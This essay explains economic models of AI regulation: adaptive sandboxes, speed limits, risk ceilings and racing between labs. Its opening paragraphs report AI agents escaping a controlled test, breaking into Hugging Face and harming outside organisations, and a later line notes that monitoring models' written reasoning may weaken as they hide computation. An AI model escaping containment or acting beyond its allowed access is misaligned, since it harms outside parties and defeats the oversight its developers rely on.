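Gradual release does not prevent harm that happens before release. OpenAI's agents once escaped from a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI now prepares a written safety case before some of its training runs, according to Business Today's *‘No amount of US pressure should justify recklessness’*.

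AI development has also been much noisier than the worst case in the theorem. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents built on its platform had intruded on or harmed more than 100 organisations, according to Dnews' *Ο Σαμ Άλτμαν επιμένει να πάρουμε το ρίσκο με την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*. Bad news does sometimes make a developer stop. Earlier incidents had led the company to pause some training. It also withheld a model that did slightly worse on some safety tests, a decision Altman attributed mostly to extra caution, according to reporter.gr's *Άλτμαν*.

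At other times, bad news leads developers to add safeguards rather than stop. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported in September 2026 that the Astra model had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI went ahead with stronger safeguards. This may have been the right decision, but the theorem assumes that a developer always stops at bad news, so it describes this case poorly.

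Frequent small failures are useful warnings if they predict large accidents. Altman told Politico that the world must accept some bad things in return for AI's benefits, but that he doesn't accept truly catastrophic risks such as a serious loss of control. This position is reasonable if small failures reveal the causes of large ones. If they don't, a company can fix one small failure after another and grow more confident that it will avoid a catastrophe, without having learned anything about what would cause one.

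The tests may be getting weaker. Researchers look for danger partly by reading the reasoning that models write out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has said that this may become less effective as models do more of their computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. In the worked example, if q falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the developer still launches after silence, but society's expected payoff drops from 2.4 to −8.4.

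The outcome is worse if the developer doesn't notice the change. If the developer still believes that q is 0.9 when q has fallen to 0.4, society expects to lose 15.6. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the developer interprets its evidence correctly, in which case society could lose at most 12.

Past successes don't settle the argument either. OpenAI's post presents the company's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2, an early language model, as outsized caution. Fortune (2025) reported that Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, accused the company of rewriting history. He argued that an immediate release would probably have turned out fine, but that this wouldn't have made it responsible given what the company knew at the time. His reasoning is sound. In the worked example, a launch at a belief of 0.75 turns out well three times out of four, even though society should expect to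 lose 15 from it.

Much of the problem would disappear if the learning weren't private. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, describes a pilot that places outside evaluators from four organisations inside the company to assess its models, safeguards and monitoring. This narrows the gap between what the company knows and what outsiders know, but someone still needs the power to stop a launch.

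### A worst case is not a forecast

Nobody chooses an AI company's evidence to hurt the public, and a regulator that always plans for the worst may give up large benefits. In the worked example, a ban on launching would make society better off by 12 if the test catches half of all dangers, but worse off by 6 if the test is perfect. Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that planning for the worst case is often a poor guide to policy, but they defend it here because they think the worst case is both plausible and very harmful.

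Private learning can also be harmful on average. If q, the share of dangers the test catches, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, society loses 1.5 on average by letting the developer test and decide. But if the regulator knows that q is at least three quarters, and any value above that is equally likely, society gains 1.5 on average. The disagreement is therefore largely about how good the tests are, which evidence could settle for some dangers.

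Koh and Sanguanmoo also consider a regulator that averages over many possible developers and ways of learning instead of assuming the worst. They show that if the regulator's uncertainty is wide enough, the best rule still includes a hard limit. This result still depends on the worst cases, because the average includes some in which the loss grows without bound, and those outweigh all the others. A regulator who thinks the harm is bounded, or who can rule those cases out, need not accept the result.

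## What rule works when the regulator cannot know what the developer learns?

In the worked example, private testing can help or hurt society, depending on how many dangers the test catches. A regulator may not know this, or how much the developer stands to lose. Koh and Sanguanmoo therefore look for the rule that guarantees society the highest minimum payoff, whatever the developer learns and however keen it is to go ahead.

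### What the rule can depend on

In the model, the regulator and the developer start with the same prior, and both learn as the technology level rises. The developer always knows at least as much as the regulator. It may also know more about the regulator's evidence, for example that the next official test is unlikely to reveal anything.

The regulator sets a charge φ(l) that the developer pays if it stops at level l. A negative charge is a subsidy, and an infinite one is a ban. The charge can change as evidence comes in, but it can depend only on evidence the regulator has by level l.

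This excludes liability, because the charge can't depend on harm that appears later. Besides the usual objections to liability, Koh and Sanguanmoo point out that a regulator could find out whether a technology was dangerous only by letting development continue until the danger became apparent, which regulation is supposed to prevent.

Each rule is judged by society's expected payoff when the developer's private evidence is as damaging as possible. If the regulator doesn't know the developer's payoffs either, the worst case also covers every developer that is no more risk-averse than society.

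### The adaptive sandbox

An adaptive sandbox charges nothing up to a hard limit L and forbids everything beyond it:

φ(l) = 0 if l ≤ L, and φ(l) = ∞ if l > L.

The limit moves with the regulator's evidence. (The name comes from regulatory sandboxes, in which firms try out new products under temporary restrictions. EU countries must set them up for AI, by August 2027 under a provisional agreement described in The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).)

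To find L, the regulator works out which stopping rule would maximize society's expected payoff if it ran the project itself with only its own evidence.

In the worked example, a regulator with a belief of 0.6 and no further evidence would never launch. The limit therefore comes just before the launch, and society gets 0 for certain. If the developer has a perfect private test, this limit makes society give up an expected gain of 6.

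If public evidence raises the regulator's belief to 0.9, the regulator should lift the limit and allow the launch. In the multi-stage version, it should allow the second stage at 0.964 and the third at 0.988. These figures assume that no more evidence is coming; otherwise, the option value of waiting would raise them.

The regulator also has to consider what it will learn from each step. Suppose it can use the limited release from the earlier example as a pilot, and the pilot reveals a danger to everyone with probability 0.9. With a prior of 0.6, running the pilot and launching only if it finds nothing is worth about 2 to society. The regulator should therefore set the limit at the end of the pilot and raise it to a full launch if no danger appears.

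If the regulator could not see the pilot's results, it would learn nothing from the pilot and should not allow it. A developer that wants permission for a pilot therefore has a good reason to let the regulator see the results.

### Why no rule guarantees more

Koh and Sanguanmoo's first theorem is that the adaptive sandbox gives the best possible guarantee, whether or not the regulator knows the developer's payoffs. The proof begins by showing that no rule can guarantee more than the regulator would achieve by running the project itself. The developer might have no private evidence, and its decisions would then depend only on things the regulator also sees, so the regulator could have made the same decisions.

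The rest of the proof shows that the sandbox always achieves at least this much. If the developer reaches the limit, it does exactly what the regulator would have done. If the developer stops earlier, Koh and Sanguanmoo have to show that society wouldn't have wanted it to continue.

They do this by comparing the two parties' views of any plan to continue, including plans such as "go on until the first warning". Let p be the developer's belief. Suppose that stopping now would give society a if the technology is safe and −b if it is dangerous, and that the plan would give A and −B on average. Each further level helps if the technology is safe and hurts if it is dangerous, so A is at least a and B is at least b.

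The developer's payoff is an increasing convex function g of society's. By Jensen's inequality, its expected payoff from the plan is at least

p × g(A) + (1 − p) × g(−B).

Suppose society would gain from the plan. Then the payoffs A and −B have at least as high an average as a and −b, and they are further apart. An increasing convex function gives a higher average to such a gamble, so the expression above is at least p × g(a) + (1 − p) × g(−b), which is what the developer gets by stopping. The developer therefore wants to continue whenever society does, so if the developer chooses to stop, society would too if it had the same evidence.

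For example, suppose the regulator's belief is 0.95, so it allows the launch and expects society to gain 5. The developer has private evidence that puts its own belief at 1 with probability 5/6 and at 0.7 with probability 1/6. At 0.7 the developer doesn't launch, because it needs a belief of at least 0.75. Society avoids an expected loss of 20 in those cases, and its overall expected payoff rises from 5 to 8.3.

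Now suppose the private evidence moves the developer's belief to 0.99 with probability 0.8 and to 0.79 with probability 0.2. The developer launches in both cases, although society would expect to lose 11 at a belief of 0.79. But the regulator's belief of 0.95 is already the weighted average of these two beliefs, so society's expected payoff across both cases is still 5.

The sandbox's limit therefore changes the worst case from weak optimism, in which the developer learns just enough to keep going, to a developer that knows nothing extra.

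The regulator can't improve the guarantee by asking the developer for reports, because in the worst case the developer has nothing to report. A lottery doesn't help either. Koh and Sanguanmoo's regulator has a prior about safety, and in the worst case it faces an ordinary decision in which choosing at random gains nothing. A lottery did help the principal in He and colleagues' model, who had no probabilities to work with.

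The guarantee also holds if the developer has to pay for its private evidence and gathers very little. The developer may still test too little, but the regulator isn't relying on tests the developer may never run. If the regulator learns nothing, the guarantee also holds despite some kinds of bad judgement by the developer, such as ignoring the future or misjudging how much it will learn.

### Why not charge or pay developers below the limit?

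The sandbox isn't the only rule with this guarantee. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that, when the developer's payoffs are unknown, a rule gives the best guarantee if and only if it meets two conditions:

- it forbids everything beyond the same limit L
- the developer never pays more for going to L than for stopping earlier

A finite charge for exceeding the limit isn't enough to enforce it, because a sufficiently keen developer would pay. A charge for activity up to the limit can also deter a launch that would be expected to benefit society. Suppose the regulator's belief is 0.95 and the developer's gains and losses are each one tenth of society's. The expected gain from a launch is 0.5 for the developer and 5 for society. A charge of 1 would deter the developer, and society would lose its expected gain.

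A subsidy for going up to the limit meets both conditions, but the second theorem is a reason for regulators to prefer a sandbox without one. One rule dominates another if it is never worse for society, whatever the developer learns or wants, and is sometimes better. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that no rule dominates the sandbox, and that the sandbox dominates every other rule that has the best guarantee and does not alternate between taxing and subsidizing progress.

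Suppose the developer's belief is either 1 or 0.7, and the regulator pays it 3 to launch. At a belief of 1, the developer would have launched anyway, so the subsidy does not change its decision. At 0.7, the subsidy raises the developer's expected payoff from −2 to +1, so it launches and society expects to lose 20. Society's overall payoff falls from 8.3 back to 5. The guarantee of 5 still holds, but society no longer benefits when the developer learns bad news.

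The condition about alternating matters because a robust rule could, for instance, charge a developer for stopping halfway and refund the charge at the limit. The total charge would rise, fall, and become infinite past the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo exclude such schedules as too complicated to be practical. With those schedules excluded, the charge can only stay level or fall until the limit, so any robust rule other than the sandbox must contain a subsidy.

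This result, like the guarantee, depends on the developer being less risk-averse than society. The developer that captured only 2 of the 10 from a safe launch would not launch below a belief of about 0.94, so a small subsidy could make it launch at 0.92, when society would benefit.

### Will the regulator keep to the limit?

The third theorem is that the sandbox is time-consistent. Whatever the developer has done so far, the regulator can never switch to a rule that would do at least as well for every possible developer and better for some.

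Under the sandbox, a developer that stops below the limit must have evidence that would make society stop too, so the regulator has no reason to offer it better terms to continue. Developers therefore have no reason to expect such an offer, which would otherwise lead them to stop on purpose.

While the developer continues, the regulator can infer that it hasn't found proof of danger, but not much else. When the developer reaches the limit and asks to go further, its belief might be 0.99 or only 0.8. The regulator can't tell which, so it has reason to keep the limit.

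Subsidies don't pass this test. Suppose a regulator has promised to pay 3 for a launch after a pilot. Once the pilot is over, the payment affects only developers with beliefs between 0.675 and 0.75, and society doesn't want any of them to launch. The regulator would therefore do better to cancel the subsidy. If the technology has a finite number of levels, then among the rules with the best guarantee, the sandbox is the only one the regulator would never want to change in this way. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove the same for limits that depend on time as well as on the level.

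The test is fairly weak because it rules out only changes that could never backfire. If a regulator guesses that most developers at the limit have excellent evidence, it might still expect to gain from relaxing the limit, which would be consistent with the theorem.

### Prices and quantities

Economists have generally preferred taxes to limits. In *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), Martin Weitzman asked when each is better for a regulator that doesn't know a firm's costs. Under a pollution tax, the firm cuts its emissions until the next cut would cost more than the tax. The regulator therefore knows what the last cut will cost but not how much pollution will remain, whereas a limit fixes the amount of pollution and leaves that cost uncertain.

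When the cost and benefit schedules are straight lines, the expected advantage of the tax is

σ² × (c − b) / (2c²),

where σ² is the variance of the firm's marginal cost, c is how steeply that cost rises as the firm cuts more, and b is how steeply the benefit of further cuts falls. With σ² = 4 and c = 1, the tax is better by 1 if b is 0.5, and the limit is better by 2 if b is 2. Weitzman (2019), in *Prices versus Quantities across Jurisdictions*, found that the same test still applies when several jurisdictions regulate pollution that crosses their borders.

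Climate change is the standard case for a tax. The damage depends on the stock of greenhouse gases built up over many years, so one year's emissions hardly change the harm from an extra tonne. Newell and Pizer, in *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, estimated that a price would produce several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit.

A technology whose potential harm triples at each stage looks like the opposite case, and Weitzman's test might favour a limit for it too. But Koh and Sanguanmoo's reason for a limit is different. Their regulator can charge a different amount at every level and revise the charges as it learns, rather than having to choose between a flat tax and a fixed quantity, and a hard limit still gives the best guarantee.

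The difference lies in what the firm knows. Weitzman's firm knows its own costs, and if it finds that cutting pollution is expensive, it cuts less, as society would want. Koh and Sanguanmoo's developer knows about the danger itself. If it becomes more confident, it continues, even though society may still want it to stop. If the regulator doesn't know how keen the developer is, it can't be sure that any finite tax will stop the developer.

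This also bears on proposals that combine limits with prices. In *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, Christoph (2026) proposes a cap on computing power with tradable permits, with riskier uses needing more permits. He notes that emissions covered by the EU's carbon market have fallen by about 47 percent since it began in 2005.

Trading works well for carbon because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it. Tradable permits to develop a risky technology would go to the highest bidder, which may be the developer society most wants to restrain. With a belief of 0.95, the developer in the worked example would pay up to 8 for a permit. Another developer, with the same possible loss, has a belief of only 0.8 but would gain 30, partly by taking customers from rivals. It would pay up to 18, although society expects to lose 10 from its launch. Weighting permits by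 risk would help only if the regulator could measure how the two developers' risks differ.

### The best tax when the learning process is known

A regulator that knows how the developer learns can use a better rule than a limit. In *An inverse optimal stopping problem for diffusion processes*, Kruse and Strack (2014) work out the payments that would make an agent follow the stopping rule a principal wants. In one of their examples, a venture capitalist wants an entrepreneur to close a firm once there is a 60 percent chance that it has become unprofitable, but the entrepreneur enjoys running the firm and would keep it open longer.

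The agent watches a signal that moves continuously and at random, and the principal sees only when the agent stops. Kruse and Strack consider cut-off rules, which tell the agent to stop when the signal X reaches some level b(t) at date t. They prove that a payment that depends only on the stopping date is enough to make the agent follow such a rule, provided that waiting becomes no more attractive as the signal rises. (The cut-off also has to satisfy some technical conditions.) The payment is

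π(t) = E[∫ₜᵀ w(s, X̃ₛ) ds],

where T is the final date and w is the agent's expected gain from waiting, per unit of time. X̃ is an imaginary version of the signal that starts at the cut-off and bounces back whenever it touches it. An agent whose signal has just reached the cut-off therefore receives what it could have expected to gain by waiting while its signal stayed below the cut-off. Apart from adding a constant, no other payment works.

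With such a tax, the regulator never has to see the developer's evidence or ask about it, but it does have to know exactly how the developer learns. Koh and Sanguanmoo note that a regulator with this knowledge and no evidence of its own could use the tax if the learning process were continuous and the developer's current belief contained everything relevant to what it might learn next. Society would then do as well as if the regulator saw all the developer's evidence.

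The problem is easier when the developer learns everything before it begins. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, in this case, a regulator that knows the developer's payoffs can achieve the best outcome by setting the right tax for each level, whatever the developer has learned. In the staged example, this tax is 6 for the first stage and 6.43 for the second.

When the developer learns as it goes, the right tax depends on how much it will learn. Suppose there are only two stages, and the first reveals whether the technology is safe. Society should try the first stage if the probability that the technology is safe is above 0.818, because a safe technology would earn another 10 in the second stage. A developer facing taxes of 6 and 6.43 would require a probability of 0.826. The regulator would have to cut the first tax to about 5.65 to correct this. The error is small here, but the regulator can't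 remove it without knowing how informative the first stage will be.

### What the guarantee costs

The most obvious objection to the sandbox is that it is too cautious. The table gives society's expected payoff in the worked example, starting from a prior of 0.6 with no public evidence. The usual developer's payoffs are unchanged. The reckless developer gains 20 from a safe launch and loses nothing from a dangerous one.

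| Rule | Usual developer, worst private test | Usual developer, perfect private test | Reckless developer, no test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −12 | 6 | −30 |
| Launch levy of 6 | 0 | 6 | −30 |
| Limit before launch | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the regulator is sure that it faces the usual developer, the levy is better than the limit, because society never loses and gains up to 6 when the private test is good. The limit is better only because the regulator might be wrong about the developer's payoffs. In this example, the chance that the developer has little to lose is therefore a stronger reason for a hard limit than anything the developer might learn.

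In reply to the charge of excessive caution, Koh and Sanguanmoo argue that the sandbox gives up little if the regulator learns quickly, because the limit soon moves to about the right place. The example supports this. A free public test that catches 95 percent of dangers guarantees society 4.2, compared with 6 if everybody knew the truth, so even perfect private evidence could add only 1.8.

If the regulator learns slowly, the paper relies on its result that a sufficiently uncertain regulator would choose a hard limit anyway. This is less convincing when the harm is bounded, as in the example. Suppose the regulator knows the developer's payoffs and knows that the private test catches at least three quarters of dangers, with every value above that equally likely. The levy is then worth 2 to society on average and the limit is worth nothing. A regulator that chose the limit would give up 2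 on average to protect society against developers it didn't expect to meet.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also suggest that a regulator should pay for its own evidence when a technology, such as AI, is hard to learn about. In the example, a public test that catches 90 percent of dangers raises the guarantee from 0 to 2.4, so the regulator should be willing to pay up to 2.4 for it.

### Where the guarantee can fail

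The guarantee depends on the regulator interpreting its evidence correctly, which is hard when the developer produces that evidence. Suppose the regulator believes that a public test catches five sixths of dangers. After a pass, it puts the probability that the technology is safe at 0.9, so it lifts the limit. If the developer has secretly chosen a version of the test that catches only half of dangers, the correct probability is 0.75. The developer is still willing to launch, and society's expected payoff is −12, the same as in the worst case with no rule.

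Koh and Sanguanmoo acknowledge that regulators have to monitor the developer's experiments. They mention compulsory reporting of clinical trials, analysis plans that researchers must write before they see the data, and fraud detection. These work better for drugs than for technologies that have no agreed standard for a good test.

The regulator must also be able to measure the technology level. Patients in a trial are easy to count, but a limit on an AI model could apply to its computing power, its users or the tasks it may perform. If the regulator limits only the number of users, the developer can give the same users a more powerful model. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that a regulator that learns nothing can use a sandbox with several dimensions, which sets a boundary around the permitted combinations of these dimensions. This helps only with dimensions the regulator has thought of and can observe.

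The rule does not depend heavily on the assumption of a shared prior. If the developer is more optimistic than the regulator for no good reason, it will want to continue whenever society would, so society still has no reason to regret a voluntary stop. The limit still prevents the developer from going too far. A needlessly pessimistic developer is a bigger problem. If the regulator's belief is 0.95 and the developer's is 0.7 on the same evidence, the developer won't launch, and society loses an expected gain of 5.

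A mistake in the regulator's prior can do more damage. If the regulator starts out too confident and permits a launch when the true probability is 0.8, society's expected loss is 10. The sandbox doesn't protect society from this kind of mistake about the technology, only from what the regulator doesn't know about the developer.

A fine can't take more than a firm has, so to enforce the limit the regulator needs other powers, such as withdrawing a licence or physically stopping the work, in every country where the developer could operate. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave politics and international coordination for later work.

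If a regulator can't impose a hard limit but knows the developer's payoffs, then of two taxes, the one that leaves the developer more risk-averse has the better worst-case guarantee. In the worked example, even a tax of 3, half the correct amount, reduces the worst expected loss from 12 to about 5.5.

None of this determines how strict a limit should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo say that a regulator can use the right kind of rule and still set the limit too low, as critics say of drug regulation, or too high, as critics say of AI. Suppose two regulators have a belief of 0.9 and use an adaptive sandbox. One puts the harm to society from a dangerous launch at 40, so it needs a belief of 0.8 and permits the launch. The other puts the harm at 990, so it needs 0.99 and forbids the launch. Both are applying the theory correctly, and only evidence about the size of the harm could show which limit is better.

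## Should a regulator limit the scale, the speed or the risk?

The adaptive sandbox limits how far a developer can go but not how fast it gets there. Speed matters because some evidence takes time to appear. If a drug damages the liver only after a year of use, a company that treats a million people in the first month, rather than starting with a thousand, will expose all of them before it learns of the damage.

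### Learning by doing and learning by waiting

In their work on speed limits, Koh and Sanguanmoo distinguish two ways of learning about a technology. In learning by doing, the evidence comes from developing or using it. In learning by waiting, evidence arrives over time even if nobody takes the technology further, for instance because outside researchers find a flaw. Learning by doing risks going too far with something irreversible, while learning by waiting delays the benefits. Some evidence, like the liver damage, requires both use and time.

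Suppose everyone in the worked example believes the technology has a 95 percent chance of being safe. The regulator can allow a launch now to everyone, to a tenth of users, or to nobody. In the last two cases, everyone else gets access after a year unless a danger has appeared. A year's delay reduces any payoff by 10 percent. If the technology is dangerous, there is a 50 percent chance of discovering this during the year, provided people are learning in the right way. The table gives society's expected payoff.

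| Who can use the technology in the first year | Danger shows up only in use | Outside research can find the danger |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| A tenth of users | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Nobody | 4.5 | 6.5 |

The regulator should start with a tenth of users if only use can reveal the danger, and with no users if outside research can reveal it just as well. It should not allow a full launch at once in either case, even though the current belief of 0.95 is above society's break-even belief of 0.9. The worst choice is a pause that produces no new information.

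Slowing down is valuable because it can keep most people away from a technology that turns out to be dangerous. The developer values this less than society does, because it bears only a third of the harm. It expects a payoff of 8.0 from launching to everyone at once and 7.9 from either slower plan, so it launches to everyone at once.

### A limit for each date

An adaptive speed limit sets a cap for each date and charges nothing below it. In the first column, the cap is a tenth of users this year and all of them next year, unless there is a warning. The regulator finds the caps as it finds the sandbox's limit, by working out how fast it would go if it ran the project itself.

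Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this rule gives society the best possible guarantee, whatever the developer learns by doing or waiting and however keen it is. The first half of the proof shows that no rule can guarantee more, and is the same as for the sandbox.

It is harder to show that society never regrets it when a developer goes slower than the cap. Such a developer gives up some payoff now for a better choice later, so the proof has to compare the sizes of these gains and losses. The central step is that

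society's gain from going slower ≥ developer's gain from going slower / g′(0),

where g′(0) is how much the developer's payoff rises when society's rises slightly above zero. In the worked example this is 1. Starting with a tenth of users costs the developer 0.1 and gains society 1.4. If better evidence made the developer want to slow down, society would gain at least as much as the developer did.

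When the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is also the only time-consistent rule with this guarantee. Any other rule with the guarantee has the same caps and imposes no net charge on the developer for reaching them. But it may reward the developer for going further, and the regulator would later want to remove those rewards so that a worried developer stops sooner.

Time can also make a technology safer, if researchers use it to find remedies or governments use it to prepare. Koh and Sanguanmoo extend the model so that a dangerous technology may become safe, but is less likely to do so once it is widely used. The best rule is still a speed limit, set to account for possible repairs. In the example, suppose that a year without users yields no new information but gives researchers a 20 percent chance of fixing a dangerous technology. The probability that the technology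 is safe rises to 0.96, and waiting is worth 5.4, compared with 5.0 for launching now.

None of this implies that AI is currently moving too fast. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments looked premature in hindsight. They thought larger systems had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm.

### The proposals to pace AI

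Two months later, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, published *How to Pace the US Frontier*. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes its four options:

- a temporary pause on improving the most advanced models, with all computing power serving customers
- minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research, such as 70 and 25 percent
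- a lag, such as nine months, before a company may use a new model in its own AI research
- a ceiling on risk, such as a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors

The first three limit what companies do with their computers and models, and so how fast they progress. (Shares of 70 and 25 percent leave only 5 percent for making models more capable.) The fourth limits the risk itself and allows any speed that stays within that limit.

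In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slower progress could allow a year or two for safety work, such as testing models, understanding what happens inside them, and making them pursue the goals their developers intend. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis soon voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists also signed a letter asking the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. Critics warned that government intervention might mainly protect the profits of the leading firms.

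Under these proposals, a regulator would have to promise little delay as well as low risk, since a foreign rival might take the lead. The AI Futures Project estimates the closest rival country is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if the leaders stopped completely.

### Can a regulator keep both promises?

Gan (Li Gan, not the Joshua Gans of earlier sections) shows that the answer depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody knows. The model covers the period between an AI that can fully automate software engineering and one that outperforms top human experts at almost everything. The hazard of catastrophe at any moment is

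(hazard from the current model + hazard from advancing) × e^(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Slower progress leaves more time to build up S, but also more time living with each model. Adding about 0.69 to S halves the hazard.

The period lasts 18 months at full speed, so it must end within 30 months if the regulator allows at most a year's delay. The hazard ceiling is 0.0492 a month for three companies together, or about 1.6 percent a month each. Without any safety knowledge, the final model alone would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.

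Dividing a hazard by 57 takes about 5.8 halvings. Gan estimates how long this takes from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats this regime as a 12-month pause and fits research productivity so that the pause produces this cut. At the fitted value, a month of research at the usual effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

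A company that used all its computing power for safety would use 20 times the usual amount but learn only 2.7 times as fast, because returns diminish. At that rate each halving takes 2.9 months, so the necessary halvings take at least 17.2 months. If the productivity of safety research is less than 0.57 (17.2/30) of the fitted value, they take more than 30 months, and no policy can satisfy both promises.

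A real policy also has to leave some computing power for development. In Gan's solution, each company first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research. Its computing power quadruples in that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with one eighth of its computers instead of half, and keep using the rest for safety research. This keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. If productivity is between 0.57 and 0.69 of that value, nobody knows whether any policy would work.

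| Policy | Productivity of safety research | Risk of catastrophe | Value of services customers lose over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | 0% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power on safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest policy of this kind if productivity is at least 1 | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent is an average over five years. Customers would get nothing for the first 30 months, which makes the policy hard to imagine in practice. The policy with the smallest losses starts with 7.5 months of pure safety research, after which customers get 39 percent of computing power. They still lose about half of the first two years' services, and the regulator can choose this policy only if it is sure that safety research is at least as productive as the fitted value.

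These inputs are judgements, as Gan says. The 18 months, 75 percent and 40 percent all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example. Other forecasters give much lower risks, and surveys of AI researchers find medians of 5 to 10 percent. Gan reports that lower risks leave the 0.57 and 0.69 unchanged, but this is because he lowers the ceiling along with the hazard. If the final model were ten times less dangerous and the ceiling stayed the same, the 0.57 would fall to about 0.25.

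The results also assume that knowledge gained from early models still applies to later ones. If half of it is lost, learning first requires higher productivity than the fitted value. Amodei thinks that safety researchers achieve much more with current models than they used to, but a regulator can't work out from that how many months it takes to halve the hazard.

The ceiling is also a weaker safeguard than it seems. A hazard that stayed at the ceiling of 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk in the table is much lower because the hazard is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

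### Fixing the risk or fixing the dates

A ceiling on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain, because the delay depends on how productive safety research is. In Gan's simulation, a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling is a year late if safety research is as productive as the fitted value. It is 25 months late if the research is half as productive, and 52 months late if it is a quarter as productive.

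Pauses, lags and minimum shares of computing power fix the dates but leave the risk uncertain. If safety research achieves nothing, slower development only prolongs exposure to each dangerous model. In that case, minimum shares that delay the final model by a year raise the probability of catastrophe by 5 percentage points. A lag on the models used for research raises it by 17 percentage points, because it adds most of the extra time late, when the models are most dangerous.

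The effect of a pause therefore depends on when it starts. Each extra month of safety research removes a fraction of all future hazard, but also adds a month of hazard from the current model. With the usual safety effort, a pause reduces the total hazard if it starts before about month 16 of the 18. After that, the current model is very dangerous and little development remains for the research to make safer. A 12-month pause at the start, with the research computers switched to safety work, cuts the risk from 75 to 15 percent.

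Stronger models can help with safety research, but Gan finds that this alone doesn't justify a later pause. If the productivity of safety research triples over the period, it is still best to pause at the start. If half of the early knowledge also becomes useless, it is best to start the pause at about month 9, but the risk is then only slightly lower, at 27 percent instead of 30.

The extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers does not delay development. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan finds that this does less harm than taking it from research if customers would get most of the computing power once development is complete, because a delay would then hurt them a lot. With a moderate limit on how much service customers can lose, taking computing power from them cuts the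 risk from 75 to 51 percent.

### What rivals change

So far, each company does what the regulator's plan requires. A company that decides for itself has less reason to slow down, as Gan shows in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Three labs compete for a commercial prize that is more likely to go to whoever finishes early, and a catastrophe at any of them ruins all three. A lab accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the total hazard by at least

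N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of labs and r is the monthly discount rate. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a lab's odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the labs stand to gain. The first term contains N because each lab counts only its own share of the hazard that it adds. With three labs, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at one half, the hurdle is about 8.3 percent. Under a common rule that slowed all three equally, nobody would gain or lose a head start, and the hurdle would be just r, or 0.25 percent.

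| Arrangement | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 18 months | 75% |
| One lab slows to the common rule's pace, the others respond | – | 57% |
| Common rule, at most a year's delay | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 69 months | 6% |

When one lab holds back, the others reduce the share of computing power they spend on research only from 50 to 35 percent. (The model doesn't predict the 18 months. Gan chooses κ so that the race takes that long.)

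A common rule does much less if a foreign rival limits the delay to a year, but a year can achieve a better result than the 47 percent above. Every lab in those results spends only 5 percent of its computing power on safety. In the earlier model, a year of delay combined with a huge safety effort left a risk of 2 percent at the same productivity, so how companies use the extra time may matter more than how much they get.

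In September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed, so in Gan's model the companies would keep racing.

### How far do racing firms go?

Even rivals that care only about profit will eventually stop, because a disaster would end their profits too. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that advance at the same speed until each stops for good. The hazard depends on how far the leading firm has gone and disappears once both have stopped.

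If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, the final level lies between two bounds. The lower bound is where a firm would stop if its rival had never started. The upper bound is where a firm would stop if it believed, at every moment, that its rival was about to stop. A firm that stops at the upper bound knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so neither goes further.

In one example, the firms share a market that grows with the technology, and the more advanced firm gets more of it. The hazard starts at 0.2 a year and grows by about half each year. The formulas give a lower bound of 1.9 years of development, when the hazard is 0.43, and an upper bound of 3.5 years, when it is 0.8. Rivalry can therefore make firms accept almost twice the hazard.

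This depends on the danger ending when development stops. If a finished model remains dangerous, stopping protects the firms much less, and whether they gain by stopping depends on how fast the hazard is growing. In the same example, two firms that were level would then never reach a point where they gained by stopping, and Fudenberg and Koh describe such firms as having nothing left to lose.

### Slow news and distrust

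If firms learn only after a delay that a rival has stopped, stopping first becomes risky, because the other firm moves ahead and the danger continues until it finds out. Fudenberg and Koh show that when the delay is long enough, there is an equilibrium in which both firms race until disaster. With shorter delays, the firms exceed the upper bound by an amount roughly proportional to the delay.

In one numerical example, a firm's own progress raises its profit by 50 percent a year and its rival's progress lowers it by 25 percent. The hazard is 1 a year, so a disaster would arrive after one year on average. If each firm is sure that the other is rational, racing forever is an equilibrium only when news takes more than 15 years on average to arrive, and almost any monitoring would deliver it sooner.

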